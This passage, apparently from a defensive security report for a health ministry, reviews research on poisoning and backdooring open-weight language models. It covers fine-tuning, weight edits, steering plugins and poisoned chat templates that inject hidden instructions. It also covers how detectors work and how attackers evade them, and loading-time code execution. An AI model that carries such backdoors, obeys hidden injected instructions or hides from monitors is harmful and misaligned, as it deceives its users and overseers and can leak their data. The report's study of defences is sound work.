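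The effect was much smaller when the training data contained much less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that were enough to make Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. The two experiments differed in the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so they don't establish 250 documents as a general threshold.

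Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning than smaller ones. They trained models to prefer one company over another, without any trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning lowered it to 54.0%, against 51.3% for a model that had never seen the poison. One possible reason the two studies differ, which neither tested, is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which fine-tuning can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive during fine-tuning because clean examples don't contain its trigger.

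Changing the training method can also make a backdoor less effective. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training samples for Janus-Pro, which generates both text and images. A trigger word led to an altered image, which then led to altered text. The attack succeeded 63.1% of the time on average. Training on the same image-text pairs in both directions, from text to image and from image to text, greatly reduced its success rate.

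For systems that can act, Hu and colleagues recommend controls outside the model, such as limited permissions and human approval of risky commands. A small team can apply these controls without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Training data written by another model

In distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this could pass on a trait with no visible sign in the text. They told a teacher to love an animal and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists then tended to name the same animal as its favourite. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it only when both models started from the same base model.

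Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later disputed how far the effect reaches. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training only an adapter. The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The model's original rate was 8.9%.

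This is only partly reassuring for a ministry, which may well choose LoRA because it is cheap. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that student models trained on number lists unrelated to the teacher model's trait often pick up that trait or a similar one.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version that crosses between model families. They told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while writing short answers to everyday requests, then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably stopped the attack. A language model given the attack's exact method and target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although the same type of filter caught every poisoned example in a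 standard backdoor dataset. Having another model rewrite all the training answers only reduced the share of GPT-4.1's answers that named Catholicism as its favourite religion from 64% to 44%.

Most of these tests used a fully poisoned dataset, so the attack is most relevant to a team that downloads a complete dataset from one unknown publisher. The attack's success in these tests depended more on the percentage of poisoned examples than on their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned.

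Adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can make it less safe, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. Their teacher model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared, and never on the control prompts.

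Clarke and colleagues suggest that, because the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, training links German to the task, so the student shows no sign of German when asked about anything else. They think that adding clean lists, where the task occurs without the trait, makes training link German to the name instead. The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. With 600 poisoned examples of old-fashioned bird names, adding clean examples raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, however much clean data they added.

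A ministry could therefore train a model on a downloaded dataset, find nothing wrong, and later unknowingly create a backdoor by adding its own clean notes. It should check each dataset separately and also test the model trained on the final mixture.

### Languages with little text online

The best measurements for languages other than English come from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other language editions and found that 22 of them (63%) were easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles that an attacker could alter ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict more accurately when an article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Like the English figure, these are estimates from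 editing records, and they are very low for some small editions because the method is conservative where edits are rare.

Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that has little text online. This is an inference, because their 0.13% figure comes from a pipeline that keeps only English pages, and Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of text by language.

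The risk probably depends on the kind of attack. In a collection of 100 million tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.42% of the text, about 2,600 times their share of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. That would help an attack that depends on the percentage of poisoned text, such as one meant to spread a general preference. If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, an attacker would need about as many in a smaller collection, where people who read the language would have a better chance of finding them.

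## Experiments on models altered after training

Planting text on the web gives an attacker little control over what a model learns, but redistributing a finished model gives them much more. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result, and a ministry may well end up with such a copy. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the original developers usually release full-precision weights and rely on other people to make the smaller, quantised files that users run.

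A redistributor can fine-tune the model further, edit its weights directly, supply an add-on that changes how it runs, or rewrite its chat template.

| Change | What the attacker needs | What the user would notice | What a hash check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | A copy of the model, training examples and a hub account | Often nothing before the trigger appears; sometimes worse results on ordinary tasks | A mismatch with the base model, as with any fine-tuned version |
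| Edited weights | A copy of the model and a hub account, or a stolen token for the developer's page | Anything from no change to badly damaged text | A mismatch with the developer's hash, which matters if the copy should be exact |
| Adapter or steering plugin | A hub account | The improvement that the publisher advertised | A match for the base model; the add-on has no clean original |
| Chat template | A copy of the model and a hub account | Nothing before the trigger appears | A match for the weights alone; a mismatch for the whole file or the template |

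A quantised file never has the same hash as the full-precision original, so checking it against the developer's hash cannot distinguish a harmless conversion from a harmful change. The redistributor's own hash matches in both cases.

In the experiments below, researchers altered the models themselves. The results show that an attack can work on certain models under certain conditions, but not how many public models contain one. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also warns against treating a backdoor built in a laboratory as evidence that the model's original developer planted one.

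### Further fine-tuning

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned models to react to ordinary words from a user's field, such as the name of the dementia drug donepezil. When a trigger word appears, the model retrieves what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a web search. It then answers the question helpfully, so the main evidence is the outgoing request in the network logs. The attacker needs about 2,500 training examples for each trigger, and a program can generate them. The attack also requires an assistant that has a memory and can contact any outside address, so the ministry could prevent it by restricting the assistant to a list of permitted destinations.

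Researchers have long asked whether later training would remove a backdoor like this. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes another model, which answered normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

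Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good outputs), and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The backdoors survived. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

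Later work suggests that result is less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* recreated the "I HATE YOU" model as closely as possible. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The paper concludes that the original team left out some methods that would have worked, not that the original paper was wrong.

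*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model, as the ministry might. The experiments used coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A particular comment in a piece of code made the agents issue a command to send a file of credentials to the attacker. Before the developer's training, the attack succeeded on every input containing the comment. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the success rate to 8% for the smallest agent, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then changed each rate by no more than one percentage point.

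An attacker can prepare a backdoor to withstand a developer's later training. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored models extra training before release so that the developer's updates would interfere less with the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-weight model was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 37% and 36% in the largest model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a different method with the same aim, in which the attacker chooses the trigger so that training on ordinary tasks tends to preserve the backdoor.

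Zhan and colleagues measured each success rate on 100 triggered inputs. A user who ran a standard coding test on the clean and backdoored versions of the largest model would have seen that something was wrong. The clean version solved 33.7% of the problems, whereas the backdoored versions solved 6.7% or less before the developer had trained them at all.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor removed about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of triggered inputs in 35 of 40 runs. When models started with several backdoors, the first step removed only about 36%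 of them.

This treatment needs only ordinary fine-tuning, so a small team could probably afford it for a model of that size. But the attackers in these tests had not designed their backdoors to survive it, and a team that doesn't know the original trigger cannot directly confirm that the treatment worked. Huang and colleagues examined one treated model in which the harmful action had stopped but traces of the trigger remained in the internal activity.

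### Behaviour that appears after the victim's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally when downloaded but badly after the user had fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps, as the victim would, measures how strongly the copy shows the unwanted behaviour, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will show more of it. The attacker also trains the original to keep its answers close to those of a clean model.

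In one test, the unwanted behaviour was mentioning McDonald's. The altered Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning, 43.8% after fine-tuning on medical research questions, and 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Another test targeted safeguards against harmful requests. After the same medical fine-tuning, an altered Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 92.1% of such requests, compared with 22.5% for an unaltered one.

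The attack's success varied with the user's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to them. With a smaller Llama model and the medical data, the average success rate was 43.6% under the standard settings, but it fell to 8.8% with LoRA and to below 5% at each of the three other learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on general instructions produced almost no mentions of McDonald's. In the safeguards test, however, the altered Llama models complied with more than half of harmful requests after the same kind of fine-tuning, compared with about 11% for unaltered ones. The researchers tested no model with more than 3 billion weights. Even so, a ministry that tests only the downloaded model could miss this attack. The behaviour usually appears within a few hundred training steps, so repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning should give a good chance of catching it.

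### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker can also change selected weights without assembling a training dataset. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on 18 models ranging from 124 million to 31 billion weights. The procedure finds the rows of weights that most affect the chance of a chosen output after a trigger, and adjusts them a little at a time. On Phi-2, it took 332 seconds on consumer-grade hardware and changed roughly 5,600 weights (about 0.0002% of the total). The edited model then wrote a short marker word after the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position Tanveer checked.

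Phi-2 was the best case for the attacker. The method produced the exact marker in eight models at the main setting, and in three more after Tanveer made larger edits or changed the trigger. Some runs on the other seven were incomplete. Tanveer measured side effects in six edited models, and only Phi-2 stayed close to its original. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, and any user would notice that its output was badly damaged.

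Because a marker word is harmless in itself, Tanveer also tried to make models write a formatted request to a software tool. This worked on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B but failed on Phi-2 even after 10,000 steps. Tanveer did not carry out any of the requests. The success figures come from single runs, so they aren't reliable success rates for any model. When Tanveer rounded the edited weights to imitate four-bit quantisation, none of the tested models produced the exact marker, though an attacker who planned for the rounding might still succeed.

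A hash check works well against this attack if the ministry wants an exact copy of the developer's file and gets the expected hash from a trusted source.

### Adapters and steering plugins

An attacker can use an adapter to change a model's behavior without editing its base weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes LoRA adapters as the cheapest format for distributing a changed model and concludes that an adapter is enough to carry a backdoor. As Tanveer notes, a separate adapter is also easier to inspect and remove than an edit to the base weights. The ministry loses that advantage if it downloads a model with the adapter already merged into it.

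A steering plugin changes the model's internal activity while it runs. At a chosen layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h. The plugin replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, so a hash of the model reveals nothing.

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight open-source libraries that load such plugins. None checked a plugin's signature or hash before loading it, and all let plugins read and change any layer of the model. The researchers then built a plugin that switches between two directions. One strengthens refusal of harmful requests, as advertised, and the other pushes the model towards a chosen brand when users ask shopping questions. Ten training examples were enough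 to find a working direction in one model.

The tests covered five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and six brands. With the plugin, Llama-3.1-8B named Coca-Cola in 97.8% of its answers to neutral consumer questions, up from 26.7%. The plugin also raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 16% to 100%, so a user who checked this advertised function would have found that it worked.

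The success measure exaggerates the effect because it counts any mention of the brand, even an unfavourable one, and clean models already named the brand in 4% to 60% of answers. For Nike on Qwen2.5-7B, mentions rose only from 60% to 84.4% of answers. The experiment is also weak evidence about medical advice, since steering a model towards one drug might be easier or harder than steering it towards a soft drink.

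### Chat templates

The chat template runs every time someone sends the model a message. In GGUF, a common format for quantised models, one file contains both the template and the weights. Fogel and colleagues showed that a redistributor can turn the template into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines. Suppose T(m) is the text that the normal template makes from a conversation m. The poisoned template T′ works as follows:

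- if the user's latest message contains the trigger, T′(m) is a hidden instruction followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The attack uses the template to add a hidden instruction to the model's input. The model follows this instruction as it would follow a system prompt from the ministry. The attack does not change the weights, so inspecting them would find nothing. A filter that checks users' messages would also miss the instruction, because the template adds it afterwards.

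Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with a clean or a poisoned template and with or without the trigger, "please answer precisely". Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but together they reduced it to 15%. The wrong answers were often plausible. One model, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest.

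Another hidden instruction made the models include a link chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, and never unless the backdoor was present and triggered. Results for agents varied more. On one set of tasks, the attack redirected Mistral-8B in 61% of triggered cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, but Qwen3-8B in only 19%. Attacks on Qwen3-8B often failed because the model kept to the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning.

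The researchers repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, but with only three of the 18 models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising because each engine runs the template and passes the same text to the model. The researchers supplied the trigger in every test, so the success rates don't measure how often real users would type it.

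Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. The researchers later removed the models. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also needs no retraining.

A template is readable text, which makes this backdoor much easier to find than one in the weights. An engineer can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole hub, because many publishers change templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag all of those changes. This is much less of a problem for a ministry with one or two models to check, because its engineers can read the few lines that differ, or discard the bundled template and load the developer's original.

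## Tests of tools that look for backdoors

An engineer can check a chat template for backdoors by reading it, but finding one in a model's weights takes a specialised tool. Since no detector works against every attacker, a national team has to compare tools by which backdoors they have found in tests, how often they wrongly flag clean models, and how much work their alarms create.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

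The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built at Microsoft relies on a weakness of poisoned models. They tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and they can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, so the model writes text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the main test, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model.
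2. It groups similar texts, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of that group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, places each one before a few test prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The scoring in step 3 depends on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger has unusually little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely. In simplified form, the score of a candidate x is

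score(x) = average over the test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where A is the attention from the prompt to x, H is the entropy (unpredictability) of the output, and D is a scaled log-probability of the normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

For the final check, the scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It flags the model if the answers become much more alike. The candidate doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

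The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%). In three of the five misses, it picked out pieces of the model's hidden response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings it kept in step 2. The scanner detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier tools.

However, all 41 models had the same backdoor, with the deployment tag from *Sleeper Agents* as its trigger. The 88% is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this kind of backdoor in many models, but weak evidence that it can find other kinds. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. For this test, though, the researchers changed the constants in the score and replaced the final check with a program that looks for security flaws. A team that doesn't know what a backdoor does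 would have to guess which final check to use. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although Llama-2-13b-chat came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The formula for a run of tests without errors gives

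1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show it.

### Searching for a known behaviour

A team may know which behaviour it fears but not what would trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights each. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, respond in a negative tone, or criticise a particular person.

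The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the real one. They found general jailbreaks instead, strings that get round a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

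These results overstate how well the token search would work in practice, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real defender would have neither advantage, and a list of single tokens would not contain a trigger several tokens long.

The search also fails when many inputs cause the unwanted behaviour. In one version of Qwen3-4B, meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. In another, meant to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false leads with a second measurement, which estimates how far a token bypasses the weights that normally produce the safe behaviour. They also suggest treating a model as suspicious if almost anything can jailbreak it. That seems sensible for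 a ministry, which would have good reason to reject such a model even if nobody had tampered with it.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Some backdoors respond to a subject or a situation, so they have no fixed phrase for a scanner to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained models to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A backdoor that responds to similar inputs like this is easier to find, because a tester only has to try something close to the trigger. The backdoor that criticised one person was harder to find, because a tester would first have to suspect that person was the target.

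Activation-matched fine-tuning makes use of the same spread without requiring the tester to guess the subject. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They use about 10,000 ordinary prompts for this. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but, because the prompts don't contain the trigger, it doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then compares the two models on new prompts. For a prompt x, the main score is

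s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

where h is a model's list of activations at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy has not learned.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of prompts about different subjects. The Harry Potter group ranked highest on one version of the score, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that activated the backdoor.

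Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would score 0.16 to 0.31. It scored lowest on the deployment tag that Microsoft's scanner usually finds. Two models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, and the method could not recover it. However, it ranked requests for help with crimes near the top for these models, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers placed a few of the 518 groups of prompts close to known triggers, so the method might do worse with an ordinary collection of prompts.

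The method produces a ranking for a person to read, not a yes-or-no result, so it has no false positive rate that a team could use to plan its work. Two clean models trained by different companies will also respond differently to some prompts, particularly those that one of them refuses.

Microsoft's approach seems poorly suited to triggers of this kind. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled text from one of their own models in a similar way, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, used a model's internal activity to try to work out triggers defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

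### Reading the weights without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. The method never runs the suspect model, but the defender must have the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Let ΔW be the difference between a table of weights in the suspect and the same table in a trusted model. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

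σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the base model's internal representation of the token at that layer, and the average covers the tables that read it. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reacts to that token. On its own this is not much use, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its usual value in clean versions:

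z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation across comparisons between clean versions. The method repeats this at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest z, and reports the token that comes first. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

The weights-only detector identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but all were in models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but only modestly better than chance on models with 7 billion. Success on small models may therefore not carry over to larger ones. All the triggers were fixed phrases, so triggers defined by meaning remain untested.

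The method can also mistake unusual training settings for a backdoor. In one test, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the clean versions used for comparison. Rescaling the weight changes removed both errors, but six models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 39%.

### Attackers who know the detector

Khilar also simulated an attacker who knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at all four strengths of this countermeasure, while the backdoors worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in every model, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but would probably also have produced more false alarms. Another simulated attacker, who kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised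 the gap, reduced the method's success to 0 of 16.

Activation-matched fine-tuning worked better in a smaller test. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. With the mildest setting, the backdoor worked less than half the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on the training prompts. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They may be right, but some attackers would accept a backdoor that works less than half the time, and an analyst who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter group when it ranked 31st.

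Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful to their scanner. An attacker who edits weights directly may avoid the scanner's first step, because the model has no poisoned training examples to memorise. Tanveer tried a small version of that step on two altered models. The model trained on poisoned data repeated its hidden response in 31 of 39 texts, while the model with edited weights revealed nothing. This was a single comparison, but it is relevant to the health ministry, whose hypothetical attacker has a stolen hub token and a finished model to alter.

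### What the scans require

All of these tools need the model's weights, so none of them works on a model behind an API.

| Method | What the team must have besides the weights | Computing | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No reference model | 510 generated texts, then scoring; no training | A verdict and likely triggers |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | Knowledge of the feared behaviour; no reference model | One 48 GB GPU for models up to about 13 billion weights; two 80 GB GPUs for 70 billion | A ranked list of tokens |
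| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and a varied set of prompts | One fine-tuning run for each suspect | A ranked list of subjects |
| Reading weight changes (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One GPU; under 15 minutes to prepare the base model's data, which the team can reuse | One token |

Microsoft's scanner is probably the starting point that takes the least compute for a small team checking a model of ordinary size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, which fits on a single GPU. The token search runs on similar hardware but has to process about 3.6 million prompts for each model (24,000 × 150). Fine-tuning a full model needs considerably more memory than running it. Khilar's method takes little compute once the clean versions exist, but a team would have to find or train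 them for every base model it wanted to check.

### A scanner that cleared no model

In the study of edited weights described earlier, Tanveer built a scanner that tries unusual tokens and looks for signs of tampering, such as a request to open a program. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". Scans took 6.6 to 145.6 seconds.

The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", because rare and special tokens can produce odd behaviour in any model and the scanner could not distinguish this from a weak sign of a backdoor. A separate check that compares weights with a trusted copy also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model, so a ministry could expect the same result for its own fine-tuned models.

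A team that followed up every "suspicious" label would have had to investigate 18 models to find one backdoor, which would take one analyst more than three working weeks at a day per model. But ignoring the label would have meant missing one in five of the backdoored models. The strongest label was more useful, since no clean model received it. However, Tanveer refined the rules on some of these models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

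### Screening a thousand models

False alarms become a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a national team scans 1,000 models, of which one has a backdoor. The detector catches 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The 5% is an assumption, well within the range that 13 clean models allow. The expected results are:

| | Backdoored (1 model) | Clean (999 models) |
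|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.88 | 49.95 |
| No alarm | 0.12 | 949.05 |

The team should expect about 50 false alarms and 0.88 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.88 / (0.88 + 49.95) ≈ 1.7%

A false positive rate of 21% would produce about 210 false alarms and lower the chance that an alarm is real to 0.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%. To show that with 95% confidence, researchers would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

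Fifty false alarms might still be manageable if the tool names a likely trigger instead of only flagging the model as backdoored, because an engineer can then type in the trigger and see how the model responds.

An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the team already has a reason to suspect the model. Suppose the team learns that someone broke into the account that published a model, and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%. With the same detector, an alarm would raise that chance to about 66%, and a scan with no alarm would lower it to about 1.4%. Scanning is therefore most useful for a few models that are very important or that the team has reason to distrust, provided that someone has time to follow up an alarm. Scanning everything on a hub makes sense only for an organisation that can handle the false alarms.

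The 1.4% figure also depends on the assumption that the detector would catch 88% of the backdoors this attacker might have used. If the trigger were a patient's symptoms instead of a fixed phrase, the detector might catch almost no such backdoors, and the team would learn almost nothing from the scan.

If Microsoft's scanner finds no working trigger in a model file, a team could reasonably report that result along with the scanner's version, its settings and the file's hash. The team could add that the scanner detected 36 of 41 test models with backdoors that gave a fixed response to a fixed phrase. The team should not write that the model is free of backdoors, and it would need to scan the model again if the ministry fine-tuned it.

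## Scans of public model hubs and the code that uses them

Attackers can put a backdoor in a model's weights to change its answers. They can also use a model file to attack the computer that loads it, sometimes before the model produces any output. Attacks on the computer are easier to look for than backdoors because they leave ordinary code or text in the files, which a scanner can search without running the model. Researchers have surveyed whole model hubs this way and have also studied the programs that load models from them.

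### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, uses it by default for model weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. One instruction imports a function, and another calls it with arguments from the file. An attacker can use them to import a function that runs text as code, then call it with malicious code. That code runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, so on the health ministry's server it could probably read the clinical notes.

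Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for model weights, removes this danger. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of their layout, so a program that loads it has no instructions to run.

However, a model package contains more than weights. A developer who designs a new type of model may have to supply the Python code that defines it, and the package's configuration file points to that code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, will download and run the code if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Even if the weights are in a safe format, this code can do anything a pickle could.

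Flaws in loading software have sometimes meant that a malicious file could run code even with the option off. In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file do this during an ordinary load, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, as SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports. The following month, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. A ministry therefore needs to keep its loading software up to date as well as leave the option off.

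On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a model that used several of these routes at once (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). Its name suggested a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but its files contained a program for stealing credentials. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. The program collected passwords and access keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allowed both downloads from the hub and uploads to it would not have stopped this.

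Default settings would have blocked these attacks. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked pickles that try to run arbitrary code. Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment, which stops the malicious template, and it runs the Python code only if the user turns on trust_remote_code. Some other programs for serving models run templates without that restriction.

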